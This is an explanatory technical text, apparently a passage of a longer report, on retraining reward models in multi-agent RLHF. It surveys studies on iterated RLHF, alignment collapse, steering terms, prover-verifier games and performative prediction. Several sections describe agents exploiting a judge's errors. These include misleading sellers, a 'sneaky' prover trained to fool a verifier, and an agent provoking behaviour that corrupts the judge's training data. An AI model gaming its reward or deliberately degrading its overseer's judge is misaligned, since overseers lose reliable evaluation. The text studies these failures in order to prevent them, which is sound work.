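In every setting, agents that discarded old data instead of buffering it did worse than agents that learned from an uncorrected buffer.

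### Which episodes to label first

When developers pay for fresh labels, they have to choose which episodes to have labelled. B-Pref compared several ways of choosing pairs of clips for the four-legged robot. The two best methods were picking pairs on which several reward models disagreed and picking pairs for which one model gave each clip close to a 50% chance of being preferred. Picking pairs to cover the widest range of behaviour was no better than picking at random. In the PEBBLE experiments, choosing uncertain pairs gave no extra benefit on two simpler robots.

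Uncertain pairs are often close to ties, so raters need a way to mark them as equal. On the four-legged robot, a teacher who marked such pairs as equal was more useful than one who always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

In B-Pref, the timing of labels mattered less than their selection, and collecting more of them early or late made little difference in most tasks. But the robots in those tasks had no co-players that were learning, and a co-player's new tactic could make late labels more valuable.

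When several agents learn at once, developers should first limit comparisons to pairs of episodes from the current agents. If 10% of the episodes in a buffer come from those agents, a random pair has only a 1% chance of containing two of them. A few comparisons between old and current episodes are still useful, because they help make the judge's scores comparable across generations.

Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share, so some comparisons should go to other episodes. With 300 comparisons, a developer might use 150 for pairs on which the judges disagree, 100 for the highest-scoring conversations and 50 for combinations of tactics that are rare in the judges' data. This split is only a judgement call, since none of these experiments tested any such split.

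### When an old label stops being right

Old labels remain valid alongside fresh ones if the rater judged what happened in a complete episode. For example, if the seller misled the buyer in conversation A and dealt honestly in conversation B, B is still the better conversation regardless of how sellers behave now.

A label can become wrong if the rater had to guess what would happen next. Suppose a rater saw only the buyer's opening messages and preferred the one that revealed the buyer's top price, because the early seller responded with a fair offer. If the current seller exploits that information, the label should now be reversed, just as the better choice in the stag hunt changed with the partner's behaviour.

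MAGPIE's theory assumes that a teacher prefers an agent's behaviour exactly when it raises the team's return, with the other agents' policies held fixed. Once those policies change, the correct preference can change too, but the system keeps all its old comparisons. Recomputing the rewards doesn't help, because the program fits the new reward model to the same old labels. Some clips are also only three steps long, so they may end before an action's consequences are visible.

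Developers can test for this by showing raters some of the old comparisons again, along with examples of how the current co-players respond. If two raters normally agree 75% of the time, about 25 of 100 labels will change through ordinary disagreement. Chance alone would change 33 or more less than 5% of the time, so developers who see that many changes would have reason to discard or replace labels of that kind. Labels on whole episodes are less likely to need this check.

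### Reweighting old comparisons

Importance weights can also make a judge's old training data resemble current play. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on its original comparisons and multiply the loss for each pair of answers by

weight = [π_now(A) / π_then(A)] × [π_now(B) / π_then(B)]

where π_then and π_now are the probabilities of writing that answer under the original and current policies. The reward model then concentrates on comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to write, without any new labels.

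They tested this by training single language models to summarise posts, with a larger reward model in place of human raters. Over three runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6% of the time with two rounds of reweighting.

However, the method also changes the KL penalty. After each round, the penalty measures movement from the newest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. A separate experiment, with one run per row, shows the effect of this change.

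| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with its value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL penalty, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, one round of reweighting | 68.6% |
| Full method, two rounds of reweighting | 71.7% |

The new KL penalty alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The remaining 4.2 points may be due to reweighting, but results in the main experiment varied by 2 to 3 points between runs. The weights were also nearly equal because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to limit noise. This turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. The evidence for the complete method is therefore much stronger than the evidence for reweighting.

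With several agents, the weight for a pair of conversations would have to include every agent's choices in both. After the 60 nats of joint movement in the earlier example, those weights would be so extreme that developers would have to flatten them at least as severely. The formula also assumes that people's preference between two given episodes stays the same, which is false for labels that depended on how the old co-players would respond. Reweighting also can't make up for a tactic that is missing from the old comparisons.

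## Retraining the judge on current play

To teach a judge about a tactic that its old comparisons don't contain, people have to label current play, and developers have to fit the judge again. When developers do this repeatedly, the process is known as iterated RLHF. A round has five steps:

1. The current agents play, and people compare pairs of their episodes.
2. The program fits a new judge to some or all of the comparisons so far.
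3. Developers decide whether the new judge supplies the reward alone or together with earlier judges.
4. They decide which policies the agents restart from.
5. The agents train until the next round is due.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared several options for steps 2, 3 and 4. Their results are the best controlled evidence on retraining, but they trained a single language model to answer one instruction at a time, so their experiments had no co-players.

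### Four rounds with a simulated rater

The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for methods that learn from human feedback. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters, and its score also served as the true reward, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The judges had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated rater picked the better one. The program then fitted a new judge, always starting from the same pretrained network, and trained the policy on the new judge's scores for 6,000 steps of PPO. Wolf and colleagues used eight random seeds for every combination of choices except the version that restarted the policy and used only the newest comparisons and judge, which had four.

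The KL penalty took only 0.02 points off the judge's score at 200 nats, so the policies had little protection from overoptimisation except the judge's accuracy. In the first round, the true reward turned negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive true reward at that distance, regardless of which comparisons their judge was trained on.

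The gap between the judge's score and the true reward narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Within every round, the gap widened again once the policy had moved far from the judge's data. Retraining therefore let the policy move further before the judge became stale, but did not prevent staleness.

### Which comparisons to keep

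By the fourth round, Wolf and colleagues had four sets of 1,000 comparisons. They fitted judges to the newest set alone, to a mixture of 1,000 drawn equally from all four sets, and to all 4,000. Using all 4,000 worked best, most clearly when the policy had moved between 50 and 200 nats. The mixture was only slightly better than the newest set alone.

Mixing old and new comparisons helped little when the total stayed at 1,000, so most of the benefit of keeping everything probably came from having four times as much data. A judge fitted to 4,000 new comparisons might have done as well or better, but the study didn't include one. However, the old comparisons have already been collected, and the only drawback of keeping them is a longer fitting time.

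### Which judge supplies the reward

Developers can also keep the old judges. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging all the judges' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the judges' weights to make a single network. With the 70-million-parameter judges, none of these clearly beat using the newest judge alone. With the larger judges, the average score and the lowest score both did much better, and by the fourth round they came close to the result from keeping all the comparisons. Both methods need every judge to score every answer, so scoring takes four times as much computing by round four.

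Averaging is riskier when co-players have invented new tactics, because the old judges' scores can outweigh the new one's. With the scores from the replay-buffer example, three old judges would each give misleading conversations 5 points and the new one would give them 2, for an average of 4.25. That is still more than the 4 points for honest conversations. Taking the lowest score would fix this case, but it would also keep a good new tactic's score low if any old judge underrates it. A single new judge fitted to all the comparisons is the better default.

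### Where the policies restart

At the start of each round, the policy can restart from the original model, continue from the end of the previous round, or start from a blend of the previous round's first and last weights. Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice. The policy that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward never got above zero in the third and fourth. A policy that restarted, with comparisons chosen the same way, improved every round.

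Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of randomness. After long training, a policy may rarely try anything but its usual responses, which leaves the new judge with nothing better to reward. For example, if the chance of an honest opening has fallen to one in 100,000, a batch of 1,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of including one. Runs with blended weights improved steadily on average, especially with the larger judge, but those that had overoptimised most didn't recover.

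Continuing isn't always harmful. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments, policies did well when the KL penalty measured movement from the newest policy instead of the original one. The policies in the AlpacaFarm experiments had trained for a fixed number of steps with almost no penalty, so many had probably passed their best point before the next round began. Developers who stop each round earlier may be able to continue safely if fresh labels show that true quality hasn't fallen.

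### What may change with several agents

Keeping old comparisons should help at least as much when several agents learn as when only one does. Co-players sometimes return to tactics they had dropped, and a team that restarts training will go through early kinds of play again. The exceptions are comparisons where the rater had to guess how a co-player would respond, since those labels can become wrong.

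When old comparisons greatly outnumber new ones, the reward model may also learn too little about a new tactic. After eight rounds of 1,500 comparisons, a tactic that appears in 10% of the newest round appears in only 150 of the 12,000 comparisons, or 1.25%. Developers could give the newest comparisons more weight in the loss, although the AlpacaFarm experiments didn't test this.

The levelling-off after three rounds is less likely to carry over when several agents learn at once. In those experiments, the kind of instructions stayed the same and only one policy changed. When a buyer learns to ask for inspection reports, the seller has a reason to look for another way to mislead, so play in the tenth round could be as unfamiliar to the judge as play in the second.

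Restarting is also harder with a team because the agents have to restart together. An untrained buyer facing a fully trained seller may be a pairing that the judge wasn't trained on. If restarted agents have to repeat all their earlier training to get back to where they were, eight rounds take 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 stretches of training instead of 8. It takes less training to save every agent's policy at each round and return the whole team to the last set that passed a check against fresh labels. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that this is safer than continuing with damaged policies, but they didn't test it.

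Recovery may also be harder. If a faulty judge has led both stag hunters to settle on hare, even a perfect new judge may not get them to hunt stag again. Developers would then have to restart both players from cooperative policies or give them practice with a partner that reliably hunts stag.

Repeated retraining may not settle down either. Wolf and colleagues note that the standard convergence theorem holds only if a small change in the judge causes only a small change in behaviour, which policy optimisation doesn't guarantee. For example, if a stag-hunt judge receives only the player's own choice and scores hare at 3, raising its score for stag from 2.9 to 3.1 switches the best choice from hare to stag.

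### Opponents that look for the judge's errors

In ordinary iterated RLHF, a judge's errors come to light only when the agents happen to exploit them. Prover-verifier games, first tried in toy settings in 2021, include a player whose job is to find those errors. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used such a game to train models on school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A larger model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct.

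Each round starts by training the verifier on a balanced mixture of solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, with the known answers as labels. The prover then trains against this fixed verifier in two roles. In the helpful role, it gets more reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role, for wrong ones that the verifier scores highly.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, even with attacks unlike those it was trained on. People with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check than those of a prover trained only to be correct, but the helpful prover solved fewer problems.

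The sneaky prover's wrong solutions give the next verifier the examples it needs, and the answer key provides correct labels without human effort. In a negotiation, people would have to label the sneaky agent's conversations. The human results suggest they would find this harder with each round, so Kirchner and colleagues' success may not transfer to tasks without known answers.

An opponent can also help the judge within an episode. In debate training, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about long texts. Language-model judges answered more accurately when the debaters had trained to win, but not when a model had trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. The study compared ways of training the debaters,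 so it supports giving the judge an informed rebuttal but doesn't show whether refitting the judge helps.

### Judges that learn throughout training

As rounds get shorter, the limiting case is a judge that learns throughout training. Multi-agent imitation learning works this way. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained agents to copy recorded expert play in small cooperative and competitive games. The judge is a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the experts' behaviour from the agents'. If the discriminator trains on equal amounts of both, its ideal output for some behaviour is

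D = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

where p_E and p_A are how often the experts and the agents behave that way. If the experts block an opponent in 2% of situations and the agents do so in 8%, D is 0.2, and the low reward teaches the agents to block less. When the frequencies match, D is 0.5.

The program can label examples automatically because it tracks which ones came from the experts and which from the agents, so the discriminator never has to fall far behind the agents' current play. But developers need recordings of good joint play, and the agents earn reward only for resembling it. The discriminator also makes a poor permanent judge, because once the agents match the experts, its ideal output is 0.5 for every example. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) structures the discriminator so that researchers can recover a reward function for each agent.

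More recent systems update judges or critics for language models without recordings of experts. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) alternates between updating one policy and one reward model, with no new human labels. It assumes that the updated policy's answers are usually better than the old policy's, and trains the reward model on pairs of old and new answers. The reward model's average score on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, rose from 84.7 to 87.0. The assumption is false when a policy has overoptimised, so this kind of retraining could reinforce the error it should correct.

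In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a critic to give an agent written advice, while a separate scorer supplies the reward. In SciWorld, a simulation of science experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent scored 82.9 when the critic learned alongside it and 68.6 when the critic stayed frozen. An agent trained without a critic scored 79.1, so the frozen critic's advice was worse than none. However, the frozen critic had apparently never trained on the task, so staleness may not fully explain its poor advice.

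In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), agents improve by editing their own code, and new versions of the judge compete to replace the current one. In an experiment on writing scientific papers, the judge matched human accept-or-reject decisions 78% of the time (±4 points) when it never changed and 91% (±7 points) when better versions could replace it. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because the system chose replacements by how well they matched such decisions.

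### A fixed set for comparing judges

To compare judge versions, developers need an anchor set, a fixed collection of episodes with trusted labels that they never use to fit a judge. One use is to put scores on a common scale. Because each refit can shift and stretch a judge's scores, developers should have every judge score the anchor set and then calculate

rescaled score = (score − anchor average) / anchor standard deviation

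| | Average on anchor set | Standard deviation on anchor set | Average on current play | Rescaled average on current play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Judge 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1.0 |

The raw average for current play doubles when judge 2 takes over, but judge 2 rates that play lower relative to the anchor set. Rescaling each judge on current play instead would hide this drop, because the average would always be zero. The common scale also keeps the effect of the KL penalty consistent. If developers don't rescale a new judge whose scores are twice as spread out, the same penalty has half the effect.

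The other use is to decide whether a new judge should replace the old one. Suppose each judge's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy, and developers keep the one with the higher measured accuracy. Iacob and colleagues show that true accuracy can then fall by at most 2η. With 400 anchor comparisons and an accuracy of about 75%, η is around 4 points at 95% confidence, so an unlucky choice could still lower true accuracy by about 8 points. Because both judges score the same comparisons, developers can reduce this uncertainty by looking only at those where the judges disagree.

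An anchor set also becomes outdated. If it contains no conversations with a new misleading tactic, a judge that has learned to penalise the tactic will score no higher on the set than the old judge, so developers may not adopt it. They should therefore keep the original set for rescaling and add a separate test set from each new round for choosing between judges. Both sets should include rare pairings of agents.

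### A schedule for 12,000 labels

Suppose developers can collect at most 12,000 comparisons and expect about 160 nats of joint movement from the agents. At 1,500 comparisons a round, that allows eight rounds, or one for every 20 nats. They train the first judge on play from the starting policies and the other seven on play after 20, 40 and so on up to 140 nats of movement.

Developers should retrain the judge each time the agents have moved a set distance, rather than after a set number of updates, because agents don't learn at a constant speed. For example, the agents might move 80 nats in the first 20,000 updates, while both sides are discovering new tactics, and take another 60,000 updates to move the next 80. The table compares retraining every 10,000 updates with retraining every 20 nats.

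| Period | Judges, fixed steps | Nats per judge | Judges, fixed movement | Nats per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20,000 updates | 2 | 40 | 4 | 20 |
| Last 60,000 updates | 6 | 13.3 | 4 | 20 |

Both schedules use eight judges and 12,000 labels. With fixed steps, each of the first two judges scores play up to 40 nats from its newest data, while the agents are changing fastest. The later judges use labels on play that has hardly changed.

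The 160 nats are the sum of eight stretches, and this sum can differ greatly from the distance between the first and last policies. In the earlier example of a shifting normal distribution, eight stretches of 20 nats would end 160 nats from the start on average if their directions were random, and 1,280 nats away if they all went in the same direction. A trigger based on distance from the original policies would therefore fire at the wrong times.

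The program should instead measure the distance from all the play that people have labelled. It can save the agents' policies from every round, calculate how likely each new episode was under each saved set, and average those probabilities. With eight equally weighted rounds, the KL divergence from this average is at most ln 8, or 2.1 nats, more than the divergence from the nearest round. Agents that restart or return to an old tactic then count as close to the data, as they should if the judge has kept its old comparisons.

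The 20-nat figure comes from the budget and doesn't guarantee that the judge is still accurate, so developers should adjust it as they go. When the trigger fires, they can first label 124 comparisons, enough for the test described earlier. If the judge agrees with people as often as it did when it was fitted, they can postpone the rest of the round and allow more movement before retraining the next judge. If agreement has fallen sharply, they should complete the round and shorten the next interval. They should also start a round early if any other check raises an alarm.

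Eight full rounds would use every label in the budget, leaving none for the anchor set or for play after the last refit. Cutting each round to 1,400 comparisons would free 800 in total, of which 400 could go to the anchor set at the start and 400 to testing the finished agents.

Iacob and colleagues instead place a checkpoint each time the total number of evaluations doubles. This limits the rescoring of old work, because each new judge may have to score everything its predecessors did. The rescoring adds up to at most twice the evaluation budget, whereas with a new judge after every evaluation it would grow with the square of the budget. But this schedule would suit these bargaining agents badly, because if the last checkpoint came after 80 of the 160 nats, a single judge would have to score the whole second half of training.

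## When retraining reinforces the judge's errors

Retraining a judge on current play doesn't necessarily improve it, because the agents' behaviour determines which episodes people label. If the agents never produce an episode that would expose an error, the error can persist however many new labels are added, even if every label is correct.

Suppose a judge scores sales pitches by adding 2 points for each unit of useful facts and 1 point for each unit of flattery. Buyers also value each unit of facts at 2 points, but they value each unit of flattery at −1. The agent maximizes the judge's score minus a penalty for extreme pitches, which equals half the sum of the squares of the two amounts and stands in for a KL penalty. The best amount of each ingredient is then equal to the judge's weight on it, so the agent uses 2 units of facts and 1 of flattery. The judge gives this pitch 5 points, but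 it is worth 3 to buyers.

The labels show that the judge's score is too high, but not which feature it overrates, because every labelled pitch contains facts and flattery in the same 2:1 ratio. Gradient descent from the old weights therefore shrinks the weights on both by the same proportion, and the agent's next pitches keep the 2:1 ratio.

| | Facts | Flattery | Judge's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
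| Before retraining | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| After one update | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| After many updates | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

By the end, the judge scores the agent's pitches without error, so testing it on current play would reveal no problem. But it still rewards flattery, and a pitch with 2 units of facts and no flattery would be worth 4.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) proves that a judge of this simple additive kind can get stuck in the same way. The proof assumes that the policy always gives its single best response. A few pitches with less flattery would get the judge unstuck. Most real policies vary enough to produce some, but a policy that has lost most of its randomness during training may not.

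### The steering term

Gauthier and colleagues treat retraining as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader because its play supplies the judge's training data. The judge is the follower, and its weights are whatever best fits that data. If θ stands for the policy's weights, φ for the judge's weights and J for the policy's expected score minus its KL penalty, the true gradient of the policy's objective has two parts:

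dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ/dθ)

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the judge as fixed. The second part, the steering term, multiplies the effect of the judge's weights on the policy's score by the effect of the policy on the judge's weights.

The researchers calculate the steering term using influence functions, a statistical tool. An episode's influence is how much the judge's weights would shift if that episode counted slightly more in the refit. It is large if the judge fits the episode badly and the rest of the data only loosely determine the relevant weights. The steering term adds a bonus to the episode's reward if that shift would raise the policy's average score, and a penalty if it would lower the score.

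Suppose the agent in the example cuts flattery from 0.6 units to zero and keeps its 1.2 units of facts. Its score from the current judge falls from 1.8 to 1.44, so ordinary training discourages the change. But the pitch's true value rises from 1.8 to 2.4, and a judge fully refitted to the new pitches would also score them at 2.4. An agent trained with the steering term would therefore drop the flattery.

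Standard training leaves the term out. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the judge's errors and retraining on the resulting data reinforces them. They also describe a variant in which retraining corrects the exploited error, but only after the policy has moved on to another.

The steering term doesn't always protect the judge. The researchers point out that it gives a bonus to samples that push the judge to overrate them. For example, if raters can't recognise a misleading claim, their labels may raise its score, which gives an agent that anticipates this effect an additional incentive to mislead.

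### Foresighted policy optimisation

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximate steering term to the reward. The exact term is too expensive for a large judge because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. Their approximation skips the inversion, uses the judge's current weights, and counts only an episode's effect on its own score. For a judge trained on squared error, the correction is

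−(judge's score − true value) × (sensitivity of the score to the judge's weights)

where the sensitivity is the squared length of the score's gradient. Suppose an honest conversation scores 4 and is worth 4, while a misleading one scores 5 and is worth 2. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the misleading conversation gets a correction of −1.5, which lowers its reward to 3.5, below the honest one's 4. This version can't give a bonus to an overrated episode, unlike the exact term.

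But it needs the true value, which developers usually don't have. The "lookahead" version instead estimates the error from the change between the judge's last two versions. If the latest refit cut a conversation's score from 5 to 4.2, the correction is −0.8 multiplied by a chosen constant. This assumes that the judge still overrates the conversation. If raters share the error, the refit won't lower the score and there will be no penalty.

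The researchers tested the true-value version in two simulations. In one, the policy chose 50 numbers, only three of which affected true quality, and an additive judge scored the result. With ordinary retraining, the policy put more and more into the 47 irrelevant numbers, and true quality fell. With the correction, the policy finished close to the best possible choice. The results were similar in the other simulation, which used a small neural network as the judge and five random seeds. These tests show that the correction can work when its estimate of the error is right, but a developer who knew the true values could train on them instead.

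### The test with Llama

In a more realistic experiment, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. At each of 500 steps, the model wrote eight answers to a prompt, and the researchers trained it to imitate the one with the highest score. They also updated the judge's final layer, using preferences from a frozen copy of Llama instead of human labels. Afterwards, a Qwen model compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

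| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-label correction against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| True-label correction against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% figure overstates how well the method could work in practice. The true-label correction used the simulated rater's preferences for all eight candidates at every step, whereas standard training used them only to update the judge. A fair comparison would have given both methods the same labels.

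The lookahead result is the one relevant to developers, but the evidence for it is weak, with a p-value of 0.029 on a one-sided test, or about 0.06 on a two-sided one. Each method had only one training run, and the p-value doesn't account for differences between runs. The lookahead estimate itself worked well, matching the direction of the judge's true error about 93% of the time.

The simulated rater preferred answers to which the original Llama assigned higher probability, so the true-label correction may have worked partly like a KL penalty, by keeping the policy close to its starting point. The comparisons also leave out the original Llama, so they don't show whether any method made the model more truthful or whether the corrections only reduced how much truthfulness it lost.

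The theory makes two assumptions that often fail for large judges. The first is that the judge's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. In the neural-network simulation, this was false at all 81 points the researchers checked during training, although the approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one that included the matrix inversion. The second assumption is that developers refit the judge almost to convergence before the policy changes much. In the Llama experiment, the judge took only one small step for every four prompts.

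### Why retraining can still help

Alignment collapse seems to contradict the finding by Wolf and colleagues that overoptimisation shrank over repeated rounds of retraining. Further tests by Gauthier and colleagues help reconcile the two. Collapse was worst when the judge had 32 units in each of its two hidden layers and learned from the latest 50 samples. With 256 units per layer, ordinary retraining largely avoided it. Keeping every past sample also brought the policy trained with the small judge close to the best result, but keeping only 500 didn't reliably help.

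A larger judge can correct its scores for new play without making its other scores worse. Old samples help because they show behaviour that the policy has abandoned. Keeping all the comparisons and restarting the policy each round, which worked best for Wolf and colleagues, both give the judge more varied data.

A shrinking gap between the judge's score and the true reward can also be misleading. In the pitch example, the gap closes from 2 points to zero while the true value falls from 3 to 1.8. True reward rose in the better runs by Wolf and colleagues, so their improvement was real, but developers need to measure both the gap and the true reward.

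### When repeated retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general condition for retraining to settle. It studies models whose predictions change the data they are later trained on. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. For a judge, the data change because the agents train on its scores.

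A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the data it produces gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each complete refit changes the distance to the stable model according to

new distance ≤ (eB/g) × old distance

- **e** is how strongly the data react when the model's weights change.
- **B** is the loss's smoothness constant, a limit on how fast its slope can change as the data or weights change.
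- **g** is the strength of the loss's convexity. A larger g means that the data determine the weights more firmly.

If e = 0.25, B = 2 and g = 1, the factor is 0.5 and the distance at least halves each round. A judge that starts 8 units from the stable one is at most 4 units away after one refit, 2 after two and 0.25 after five. If e is 0.6 instead, the factor is 1.2, and the formula allows the distance to grow from 8 to 9.6 and then 11.5. Retraining might still settle, but it isn't guaranteed to.

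*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then makes the model's prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. According to the paper, such sudden changes in outcome are common when people act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. Agents that always take the highest-scoring action can react just as suddenly to a small change in the judge.

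Developers can lower the factor by adding data that the judge doesn't affect. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data is unaffected by the model, the factor is multiplied by 1 − α. If half of the judge's data were a fixed set of comparisons, a factor of 1.2 would fall to 0.6. A stronger KL penalty should also help, because it makes the agents change less in response to each new judge.

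These guarantees are hard to apply to a real judge. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that none of them holds if the loss isn't strongly convex and smooth or if the data respond too strongly to the model. When each round has only a limited sample, Perdomo and colleagues require a factor below 0.5, and even then they prove only that the model ends up near the stable one. They also assume that the same model always produces the same data. Agents that restart from the same policies each round roughly satisfy this assumption, but agents that continue training don't, because their play also depends on earlier judges.

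Developers can instead measure how much the judge's rescaled scores on the anchor set change with each refit. Average changes of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 points over three refits would suggest that the judge is settling, while changes of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 would not.

### A stable model can be the worst one

Retraining can settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the stable model has the highest possible loss. The model is a single number θ, and the data move to eθ in response. With B = g = 1 and e = 0.8, the factor is 0.8, so retraining is certain to settle. Suppose θ must lie between −10 and 10 and training starts at 10, one of the two best values.

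| Model (θ) | Loss on the previous model's data | Loss after the data react |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | −30 |
| 8 | −32 | −19.2 |
| 6.4 | −20.5 | −12.3 |
| 0 (stable) | 0 | 0 |

Moving the model from 10 to 8 looks like an improvement because it lowers the loss on the existing data from −30 to −32, but the loss rises to −19.2 once the data change in response. Each refit repeats this mistake until the model reaches zero, where no further refit looks worthwhile. In this family of examples, retraining leads to the worst model whenever the factor is between 0.5 and 1.

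### Policies and players that change their own data

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the idea to a policy that changes its environment's rewards and behaviour. In its simplest example, an agent plays action *a* with probability *p* and action *b* otherwise. The reward is ½ − *ep* for *a* and ½ + *ep* for *b*. Since *b* has the higher reward whenever *p* is above zero, repeated training moves the agent towards always playing *b*, which gives a reward of ½. But playing *a* with probability ¼ would raise the average reward to ½ + *e*/8, because playing *a* more often increases the reward for *b*.

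Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated training converges if the agent is penalized heavily enough for concentrating on a few situations and actions. They tested this on a grid where one agent steered a shared piece and other agents could overrule it. When the other agents switched sharply to whatever looked best, training never converged under a moderate penalty. The rewards were known and the other agents reacted by a fixed formula, so the experiment is closer to training alongside agents that respond to the learner than to retraining a judge.

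When several players train models, each one's data can depend on everyone's models. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of competing navigation apps. Drivers follow the apps' forecasts, so every forecast affects the traffic that all the apps learn from. The apps are at a stable equilibrium if retraining on the current traffic would not change any of their models. At a Nash equilibrium, no app could gain by changing its model, even after allowing for how drivers would react.

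Narang and colleagues show that repeated retraining can reach a stable equilibrium under fairly mild conditions, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium efficiently requires stronger conditions. The same gap exists in reinforcement learning. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that earlier methods, including one for several competing agents, sought only stability.

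### Several agents sharing one judge

In the navigation example, each player retrains its own model. When agents share a judge, they all contribute data to a single model, and each bears only part of the harm from corrupting it. This is an inference from a formula that Gauthier and colleagues derived for one policy and one judge.

When there are several agents, each agent's steering term includes the judge's effect on its own score but not on the others' scores. Suppose several sellers work in separate conversations and supply equal shares of the judge's training data. A misleading tactic raises a seller's score by 2 points now. If all the sellers use it, the retrained judge lowers each seller's score by 6 points later. One seller's use of the tactic therefore lowers every seller's later score by 6 points divided by the number of sellers.

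| Sellers | Gain now | Own later loss from own use | Net effect of own use | Net result for each if all use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 | −4 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 | +1.25 | −4 |

One or two sellers trained with the exact steering term would avoid the tactic. With four or more, each seller gains by using it whatever the others do, and all end up 4 points worse off. Standard training doesn't account for the later loss however many sellers there are, so the number of sellers matters only when developers try to add foresight.

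Agents that all receive the team's total reward don't have this problem, because each one's steering term includes the whole loss. For agents with separate rewards, developers could calculate each agent's steering term from its effect on everyone's scores. The approximate correction also avoids the problem, because it depends on how much the judge overrates an episode, not on how many agents share the judge.

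Competing agents may gain from making the judge less accurate. If a seller's reward is its own score minus the buyer's, the seller gains from any change that makes the judge score buyers lower. It could provoke buyers into challenging its claims rudely. Raters would mark those conversations down, and the retrained judge could then penalise polite challenges too, so buyers would learn to stop challenging false claims. An exact steering term would reward the seller for causing this, so developers who train competing agents should prefer the approximate correction and include polite challenges from other sources in the judge's training data.

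## Training against a population of opponents

Developers can choose which versions of its co-players an agent trains with, even though they can't stop those co-players from changing as they learn. An opponent population is a stored set of policies, usually past checkpoints, from which the training program draws co-players. Researchers developed the method for games with a known score, and every experiment in this section takes its reward from the rules of the task rather than from a learned reward model.

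### The cycle in plain self-play

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player repeatedly trains against its own latest version until it has learned the best response. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats its predecessor every time, so the training results look excellent, but the fourth version is no better than the first.

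Fictitious play, a method from 1951, trains each new version against an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. The table shows this method from the same starting point. When two moves are equally good, the player picks the one it hasn't just been using.

| Earlier versions (rock, paper, scissors) | Best response | Its average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Paper | 0.50 |
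| 1, 2, 0 | Scissors | 0.33 |
| 1, 2, 1 | Scissors | 0.25 |
| 1, 2, 2 | Scissors | 0.20 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Rock | 0.17 |

After 30 versions, the mixture contains 10 that play rock, 11 that play paper and 9 that play scissors, and no policy can average more than about 0.03 points against it. In any two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium.

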